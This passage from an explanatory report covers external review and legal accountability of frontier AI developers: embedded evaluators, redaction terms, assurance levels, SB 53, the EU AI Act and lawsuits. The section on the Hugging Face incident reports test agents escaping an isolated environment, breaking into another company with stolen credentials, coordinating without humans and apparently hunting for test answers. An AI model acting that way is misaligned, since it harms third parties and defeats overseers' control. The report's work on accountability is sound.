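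Staff can tell a reviewer about problems that nobody wrote down. Limited access to staff has become the main complaint about OpenAI's program. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

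OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards explains why the terms differ between companies, but not why an employee with a concern should need OpenAI's involvement to discuss it with a reviewer. That employee may know about a problem the company missed or would prefer not to discuss.

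Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has a reasonable basis, since an engineer's casual remark can be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI some control over leads it dislikes. Apollo can limit the damage by reporting when OpenAI declined to attest to something and how that affected Apollo's conclusions.

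Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, who include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) compares METR's team to the bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's access was still limited during its study of research acceleration.

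### Selection and payment

In all these arrangements, the developer chose its reviewer. A company that can pick among several evaluators, or replace one after a harsh report, has some influence over the result even if it never asks for changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods before people move between a developer and an auditor, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. OpenAI reports in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it has its own rules on conflict disclosures and waiting periods.

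OpenAI must also approve the individuals who will work there for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A company needs some right to screen people before giving them access to its models, but it should have to give a reason for each rejection, and the reviewer should be free to publish how many people the company rejected.

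Transluce, like METR's team at Anthropic, is taking no fee. OpenAI covers only Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace. Refusing fees removes an obvious incentive to please the company, but the reviewer still depends on the company for future access. Losing access to a leading developer would make an evaluator's work much less valuable to donors and the public.

Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has the least independent role, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Outsiders should give Goodfire's findings less weight than those of a reviewer whose job is to inform the public, though Goodfire may well make OpenAI's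 models safer.

Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A reader would want to know how much a large consulting firm such as Accenture earns from the evaluation and how much other business it does with Anthropic.

### Publication and redactions

The right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. Anthropic can't veto the embedded METR team's reports, though it can require some redactions. It could, however, have vetoed METR's lighter review of the August misalignment argument.

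A reviewer may be unable to publish its evidence even if the developer has no veto. For example, METR's November report left out most of its best evidence on research acceleration because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

Apollo has agreed to a redaction rule at OpenAI that other reviewers should copy. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. This rule would be easier to enforce if OpenAI had to record the reason for each redaction, since a company can call almost any internal information confidential.

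Transluce accepted a more serious restriction. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models, even if they find the worst problem there. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would at least learn about the problem. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

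The table compares these terms with those for outside evaluators under the EU code's Measure 3.5, which covers models already on the market.

| Reviewer | Access | Can the developer block or delay publication? | What can it redact? | What can the reviewer publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff in the offices, with company equipment and internal tools | It has no veto | Sensitive non-public information | Risk assessments, and whether redactions affected them |
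| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; pre-approved employees | It can block information from employees that Apollo can't establish independently | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Two reports, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one large training run | It can request a delay | Confidential information | Its own findings |
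| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | It can block all results about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Findings on released models, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, for monitoring and debugging training | It can request a delay | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
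| Evaluators under Measure 3.5 | The most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and their reasoning where available | It can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases | The measure provides no general right to redact | Findings, with protection from retaliation if they follow the rules |

How a report marks its redactions also affects what readers can learn from it. If a black bar replaces the removed text, readers can see which step of the argument they can't check. If the report also briefly describes what was removed, such as "results of an internal test of research ability", they know what to ask for. If the company deletes a sentence and closes the gap, they won't know that anything is missing. For its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR saw a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions,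 and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Publishing a list like this is useful even when every item on it stays confidential.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before a reviewer publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, because publishing it immediately would help attackers, but much less sense for a finding that the company's risk estimate is missing a factor. The agreement should limit the delay to findings that someone could exploit, and set a date after which the reviewer can publish even if the company hasn't fixed the problem.

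### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors can state how much confidence their work justifies. Without such a statement, people who hear that an outsider has audited a company may assume that the auditor would have caught a lie.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and its conclusions are mainly about a particular system. If the auditor finds no problems, outsiders have reason to believe that the company's argument holds up if the company's facts are right. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level reached in practice when they wrote, and most outside testing fell short of it. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples.

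At AAL-2, the auditor must use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company. For example, the auditor might compare executives' account of a release decision with meeting records and staff interviews. A clean result would make an honest mistake or a selective account much less likely, though a determined company could still hide something. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

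At AAL-3, auditors would rely on even fewer assumptions and examine a wider range of systems and internal processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. They would need to account for the company's computing hardware to make sure they had been shown every important model. If the company's chips had done 10% more work than its listed projects could explain, the auditors would have to find out whether the records were sloppy or the company had trained a model in secret. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level technically or organizationally feasible yet.

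METR's autumn work at Anthropic probably comes closer to AAL-2 on this scale than the pilot review did, since the team had much more access to staff and unpublished data, but it studied only one question. Nobody appears to have published an AAL-2 audit of the decision to release a frontier model.

The levels measure how far readers can trust the audit, and a high level doesn't mean the company is safe. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company is taking an enormous risk. Several people who wrote the proposal also work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain influence and work if companies adopt it. Governments should get advice from people without that interest before they make the proposal mandatory, though the interest isn't a reason to reject it.

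### Cost, security, auditors and standards

A team of six, the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, would do two person-years of work in four months. Even at an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that would cost $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. Delay and the demands on the company's own researchers are larger burdens. A six-week delay could be very expensive for a company competing to release the best model, but starting the review during training would avoid much of the delay. The direct cost could be an obstacle for a small developer, and sharing test methods or paying reviewers from a common fund would help.

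Developers also worry, with some reason, that reviewers will leak their secrets or lose them to hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

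The best reply is to keep the evidence at the developer. METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment, and OpenAI provides on-site devices to Transluce. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These measures don't fully solve the problem when an evaluator works for competing companies, as METR now does at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff will remember what they learned at one company while working at the other, so separate teams would be safer where there are enough people.

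There often aren't enough qualified reviewers. A few organizations do most of the deep reviews, so a mistake in one organization's methods could affect judgments about several companies. Expanding the field quickly could make this worse if new auditors know how to complete a checklist but can't tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation, teams drawn from several organizations, and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The registry and verification criteria that California adopted in September 2026 could help developers find qualified people, although being listed doesn't prove that a reviewer is skilled.

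The lack of agreed standards is harder to fix. Cotra thinks it is too early to write good standards for loss of control, because researchers don't yet know which safety practices work. Reviewers can still agree on how to run a review before they agree on what makes a model safe. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will make it easier to notice when a company gives one reviewer much worse terms than another, though it won't help anyone decide how much risk to accept.

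### Who can require a review

Most of these reviews happen because the developer agreed to them. One exception is at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to require an external review. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of its board. A review that executives can't cancel is more credible than one they arranged themselves. But the power matters only if the Trust uses it. It also matters whether the Trust chose the reviewer, set the question and received the unredacted result.

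A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill in September. The final law only requires developers to disclose their use of third parties, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

As of early December 2026, no law in force appears to require an independent audit of a developer's reasons for accepting frontier risk. The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, will cover only compliance.

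The EU code currently comes closest to requiring outside testing, at least for developers that have signed it. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer can skip the outside tests if the model qualifies as at least as safe as an approved reference model, or if the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone suitable. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

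The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the offer as well as proof that the developer advertised it. Appendix 3.5 is also about testing models, and it doesn't require evaluators to judge whether the developer's safety margin is large enough or its reasons for proceeding make sense.

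Measure 3.5 also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for testing after release, both to their most capable released versions and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also may not retaliate against evaluators who publish findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data or deliberately disrupting the service.

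One of these rules is that evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The delay can be longer if publishing would, for example, materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is six weeks, and OpenAI released Astra's successor about ten weeks after Astra, so a finding could stay secret for more than half the time that a model is the company's newest. The limit is still much better than an open-ended right to delay, but it won't help Transluce publish what it learns about OpenAI's internal-only models, because Measure 3.5 covers models on the market.

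### Checking evidence that stays confidential

The simplest way to make secret evidence useful to the public is for the reviewer to state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic for the November publications gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on redacted information. Transluce and Apollo Research have similar rights at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement.

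In a good statement, the reviewer says whether they would reach the same conclusion from the public evidence alone, and whether the public version leaves out anything that would make a reader more worried. Both can be true if the public evidence supports a rating of "low" but the secret evidence puts the risk near the top of that range. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, so the statement is more credible from an organization that has publicly disagreed with the company before.

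A second method is to put the secret evidence in an annex that only a regulator can read. The public report would list what the annex contains, and the reviewer would state that the two versions reach the same conclusions. For a European release, the annex could go to the AI Office with the Model Report. The regulator can act on the evidence, but the public can't tell whether an official has studied it unless the regulator publishes at least the date and result of its examination.

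Cryptographic fingerprints solve a narrower problem, which is proving that nobody changed a document or model after a certain date. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make another file with the same one. A company could use this to fix its acceptance criterion before testing a model:

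1. It writes the criterion in a document *d* and generates a long random number *r*.
2. It publishes the fingerprint *c* = *H*(*r*, *d*), where *H* is the hash function.
3. After testing, it gives *r* and *d* to a reviewer, or publishes them.
4. The reviewer recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it matches *c*.

The random number *r* stops people from guessing the document's contents. If the only unknown part were a threshold between 0 and 1 with three decimal places, anyone could try all 1,001 possibilities in an instant. With *r* included, they would have to guess both the threshold and *r*.

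If OpenAI had done this for its four biology thresholds, readers would know whether it set them before it saw Astra's scores. The method takes little effort and keeps the document's contents private until the company chooses to reveal them. But a company could cheat by publishing fingerprints of ten documents with different thresholds and later revealing only the one that its model happened to pass. To prevent this, it should publish one fingerprint for each decision and tell a reviewer in advance what the document covers. The fingerprint also can't prove that anything in the document is true.

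For a model, the reviewer should take fingerprints of the weights and of the settings around them, including the system prompt, filters and tool permissions, because a company can make a model more dangerous by turning off a filter without changing the weights. Legitimate changes, such as compressing the weights to cut running costs, also alter the fingerprint, so the reviewer should ask the company to explain a mismatch before assuming wrongdoing. A matching fingerprint on a stored file doesn't prove that customers are using that file. Someone has to inspect the live system to check this, and the company can still change the system afterward.

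## Contesting a judgment through regulators, courts and public complaint

An outside reviewer who finds a flaw in a developer's reasoning can usually publish the finding, but can't make the developer act on it. Regulators and courts can, if a challenger gives them a legal ground. The most natural objection to a release is that the company accepted too much risk, but SB 53 provides no way to bring that challenge.

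### What a challenger can allege

A challenger can allege that a developer broke its own safety framework, made a false or misleading statement, omitted a legally required disclosure, or accepted too much risk. These claims need different evidence, because a company could follow its framework and describe it honestly while still accepting far too much risk, or break the framework without endangering anyone.

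SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their frameworks, for misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, and for failing to publish or send what the law requires. According to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny, the state's Attorney General enforces these penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, so a nonprofit that spots a violation has to persuade that office to act.

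Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that mitigates too little breaks the law even if it has kept all its promises. But the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, and the AI Office would have to show that the developer's measures fell short.

The Act is weaker than SB 53 on broken promises and public statements. It doesn't directly prohibit a developer from departing from its own framework. A signatory to the EU code that did so would break its commitments and have trouble using the code as evidence that it complies with the Act. The fines for misleading information apply to a developer's answers to formal requests from the Commission, not to public statements such as blog posts.

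| Ground | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer broke its own framework | Yes, for large developers | Indirectly, through the code |
| It made a false or misleading statement | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | Yes, in answers to formal requests |
| It left out a required disclosure | Yes | Yes, but it owes most disclosures to the AI Office, so outsiders rarely know what is missing |
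| It accepted too much risk | No | Yes, through the duty to mitigate systemic risks |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its first complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

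Midas argued that the framework required safeguards to stop a model with this rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if the cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

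If Midas read the condition correctly, OpenAI broke its framework no matter how little autonomy the model had, but on OpenAI's reading the complaint depends on how autonomous the model was, which outsiders couldn't easily check. OpenAI based its view on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Midas replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a fair reason for doubt, though a model can top a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

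OpenAI generally treats a model as over a capability threshold when it can't rule that out. It seems to have been less cautious about autonomy in this case, since it concluded that the model was below the threshold without having a definitive test.

The timing of the clarification also weakens OpenAI's position. A company that removes a duty by "clarifying" its framework avoids publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for a change. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original text was unambiguous. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a court could reasonably do the same with a safety framework, although SB 53 doesn't require this.

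Nolan asked the Attorney General's office about the complaint. A representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The complaint about Astra and GPT-5.6

The second complaint followed in September, less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By then OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designated for compliance with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Midas alleged at least three violations. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September, and had not published a risk tier for any of them. Midas also complained that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control, one of the framework's four risk categories.

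OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer framework explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

This reply works better for some risks than for others. OpenAI could argue that it had in effect assigned Astra a cyber tier, because the highest cyber tier closely matches Critical. It can't argue this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The complaint about harmful manipulation is weaker than it sounds in the press. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to a tier in all four categories, but the framework contains no tiers for manipulation.

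The loss-of-control allegation is the strongest part of the complaint. If OpenAI never assessed this risk, it seems to have broken its framework. If it did assess the risk but didn't summarize the assessment in the system card, it seems to have omitted a disclosure that SB 53 requires. OpenAI's best defense is probably that SB 53 doesn't prescribe a format, so the Astra card's many pages on evading monitors and misaligned behavior are the summary. A court would then have to decide whether evidence without a conclusion counts as a summary of an assessment.

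The table shows how far outsiders could get on the two complaints with public documents alone.

| Question | What public documents establish |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI rate GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity? | Yes |
| Did that rating alone require extra safeguards? | The text is public, but the two sides read it differently |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy? | Not settled; OpenAI relied partly on internal judgment |
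| Did OpenAI publish risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra? | No, it didn't |
| Did OpenAI assign tiers internally? | Unknown |
| Did OpenAI test Astra for abilities relevant to loss of control? | Yes |
| Did OpenAI reach a conclusion about the level of that risk? | It published none; an unpublished one may exist |

A missing disclosure is the easiest violation for outsiders to prove, because they need only the law, the framework and the published documents. To prove that a company broke its framework, they often need to know what it did internally. A misleading statement can be the hardest to prove, because someone has to know the facts that the company didn't disclose.

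### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

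The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to their cybersecurity test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had collaborated through message boards without human involvement.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. It later said that the incident hadn't affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's might have concluded that the agents hadn't accessed anyone's data.

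California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

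Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on Monday, November 16. Some accounts say November 15, possibly because the web page for the state's announcement, the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), carries that publication date.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies act against a public nuisance. Both laws are older than SB 53, and neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53, so it would be a mistake to call this the first SB 53 case. In a later passage, quoted in Lansing's *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*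 (2026), the state describes its purpose as enforcing "California's consumer protection laws" and ending the nuisance.

The state could still use SB 53 in the case without seeking SB 53's own penalty, because a plaintiff can prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law by proving that the defendant violated another statute.

Bonta's allegations resemble several of the grounds that SB 53 recognizes. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests while, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

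OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua. This is probably the most useful allegation for assessing OpenAI's disclosures. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had kept more than 53 incidents from the public, about two-thirds of the total. The definitions could differ, since an agent that briefly visits a forbidden website is much less serious than one that breaks into another company. A critic should ask for the full list with a description of each incident, because the number alone doesn't show how dangerous they were.

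The nuisance claim comes closest to an allegation that OpenAI accepted too much risk, because the state can win it without proving that OpenAI broke a promise. It has to show that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with rights the public shares. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state fears interference with power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. But the suit is about how OpenAI developed and tested its models, so a win for the state wouldn't establish that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra with its safeguards on.

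OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident, and to its stronger safeguards. If other companies have the same problem, that may justify investigating them too or writing a rule for the whole industry, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

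### What the state could obtain, and what it could win

Even an Attorney General with a subpoena can have trouble getting evidence. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered a subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

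The lawsuit may give the state a better way to get documents, because each side in a civil case can generally demand relevant evidence from the other and ask the judge to order it. Some of that evidence might become public at trial, but this could take years, and the models in question will probably be obsolete by then.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. But courts have some freedom in counting violations, and California courts have sometimes counted one for each misleading communication or each person misled. If a million people were misled and the court counted one violation for each, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

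The court orders that Bonta wants could matter more than the fines. He is asking the judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, and give up any resulting profits. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, notes that the orders would cover how the company tests its models.

SB 53's penalties are small for companies the size of OpenAI. The three violations that Midas alleged in September would cost OpenAI at most $3 million if each counted as a single violation. That is 0.6% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for the law's heavier duties, and it might be much less than the cost of delaying a flagship model by a week. An official finding that OpenAI had broken its safety framework would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

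As of early December 2026, California's attorney general doesn't appear to have publicly brought any case for penalties under SB 53, and neither Midas complaint has led to an announced case. This is weak evidence about whether the complaints were right, because the office doesn't comment on possible investigations and had a more serious incident to pursue after July.

### A private suit over the level of risk

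Four nonprofits went further than the state in November 2026 by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. They are seeking a court order rather than damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies themselves assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

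Much of their evidence consists of statements by the companies' leaders. They cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

It's reasonable to ask why a company would continue after making such alarming statements, but Amodei's 25% is a forecast about the future of AI as a whole, including what other companies and governments do. A court can't infer from it how much risk remains from a particular Claude model with its safeguards running, or how much would remain if Anthropic stopped and its competitors didn't. To contest a release on this ground, a challenger needs a risk estimate for that release, which companies rarely publish.

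The nonprofits would also have to show, as private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, that they lost money or property because of the practice, and the risk of a future catastrophe is hard to present as such a loss. If they met that requirement, a judge would have to decide how much risk is tolerable without a threshold set by the legislature. The suit could also discourage disclosure, because executives who see their own risk estimates in a complaint may stop giving them.

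### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission can consider the level of risk directly. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

The Commission will normally start by requesting documents. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For Astra, it could ask OpenAI for each safeguard's efficacy threshold, the date OpenAI set it, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The AI Office sent its first information requests on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, though a request isn't itself a finding of wrongdoing.

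Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, even if the documents are sufficient. For either purpose, it can demand access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The UK institute's test measured only what Astra can do without its safeguards, so an evaluation with them switched on would fill an obvious gap.

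Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can order a developer to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard is harder to meet if a model has caused no known harm, because the Commission's case rests on the same uncertain estimates that the developer used, and the developer will know much more about the model.

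The fines are much larger than California's. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model as well as for breaking the underlying rules. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

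Many disputes may never reach court. Before requiring measures, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers. This could fix a weak safeguard much faster than years of litigation. But outsiders may learn that the developer agreed to change something without learning what the AI Office thought was wrong with the original decision.

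### Who can complain, and to whom

Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about its developer. Article 89 requires them to give the relevant facts, the provisions they think the developer broke, and their reasons. A hospital software company that uses Astra might qualify. A patient or journalist would not, though either could still write to the AI Office. They and others can also complain to national authorities about infringements of the Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

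Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to. A researcher with evidence that a model is too dangerous may do better to persuade the panel than to complain publicly.

Employees can often provide information that outsiders lack, such as that a company assigned a risk tier and didn't publish it. The European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports about AI Act violations in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such violations since August 2, 2026. It's unclear how much that protection would help an engineer who works in San Francisco for an American company.

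SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or created a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who saw a disabled filter would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

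Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives developers' reports. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Quiroz-Gutierrez explains. This channel is for incidents, so a complaint that a developer left a risk tier out of a system card should go to the Attorney General.

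A complaint is more likely to succeed if it quotes the promise from a dated copy of the document, states the fact that conflicts with it, and names the record that would settle the matter. An official can do more with "OpenAI's framework has tiers for loss of control, the Astra card assigns none, and we ask you to obtain the internal assessment" than with "OpenAI was reckless with Astra", because the first identifies a document to request.

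### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Critics of SB 53's approach argue that punishing companies for breaking their own promises will encourage them to promise less. OpenAI was vulnerable to the September complaint because it had published risk tiers. If it had written only that senior staff would use their judgment about loss of control, Midas could not have pointed to a missing tier, and the public would have known less.

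Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires very little of companies. He said a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and follow it, and can change the plan as needed. An analysis for the California Assembly, written before the final amendments, similarly called the bill a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

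One reply is that vagueness protects a company less than it seems to. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute happened because OpenAI's wording was unclear, and the company had to defend its interpretation in public. General assurances can be risky too. Bonta's suit challenges broad claims about monitoring and secure test environments, and a company that says its safeguards are "robust" can still mislead people if it knows they often fail. SB 53 also requires frameworks to cover ten topics, so a company can't comply by saying nothing about them.

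These replies don't fully answer the objection. A statement has to conflict with some fact to be misleading, and "we carefully consider all relevant risks" conflicts with very few. A developer can cover all ten topics without naming a result that would stop a release. The critics are right that, under SB 53 alone, a vague framework is probably the safest legally.

The incentive is weaker for companies that also sell in Europe, because they must give the AI Office their reasons and must reduce risk whatever they promise in their frameworks. If the AI Office thinks that a vague criterion allowed a dangerous release, it can ask how the company applied the criterion and test the model. California has no equivalent, except for older laws such as those cited in Bonta's suit.

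It's too early to know how companies will respond. OpenAI published its risk tiers five months after SB 53 took effect, so the law didn't deter it from making specific commitments. But its promise to publish its reasoning for major releases remains in a separate framework, which may not be binding under SB 53. Outsiders can test the critics' prediction by comparing each company's successive frameworks and counting the measurable commitments it has dropped.

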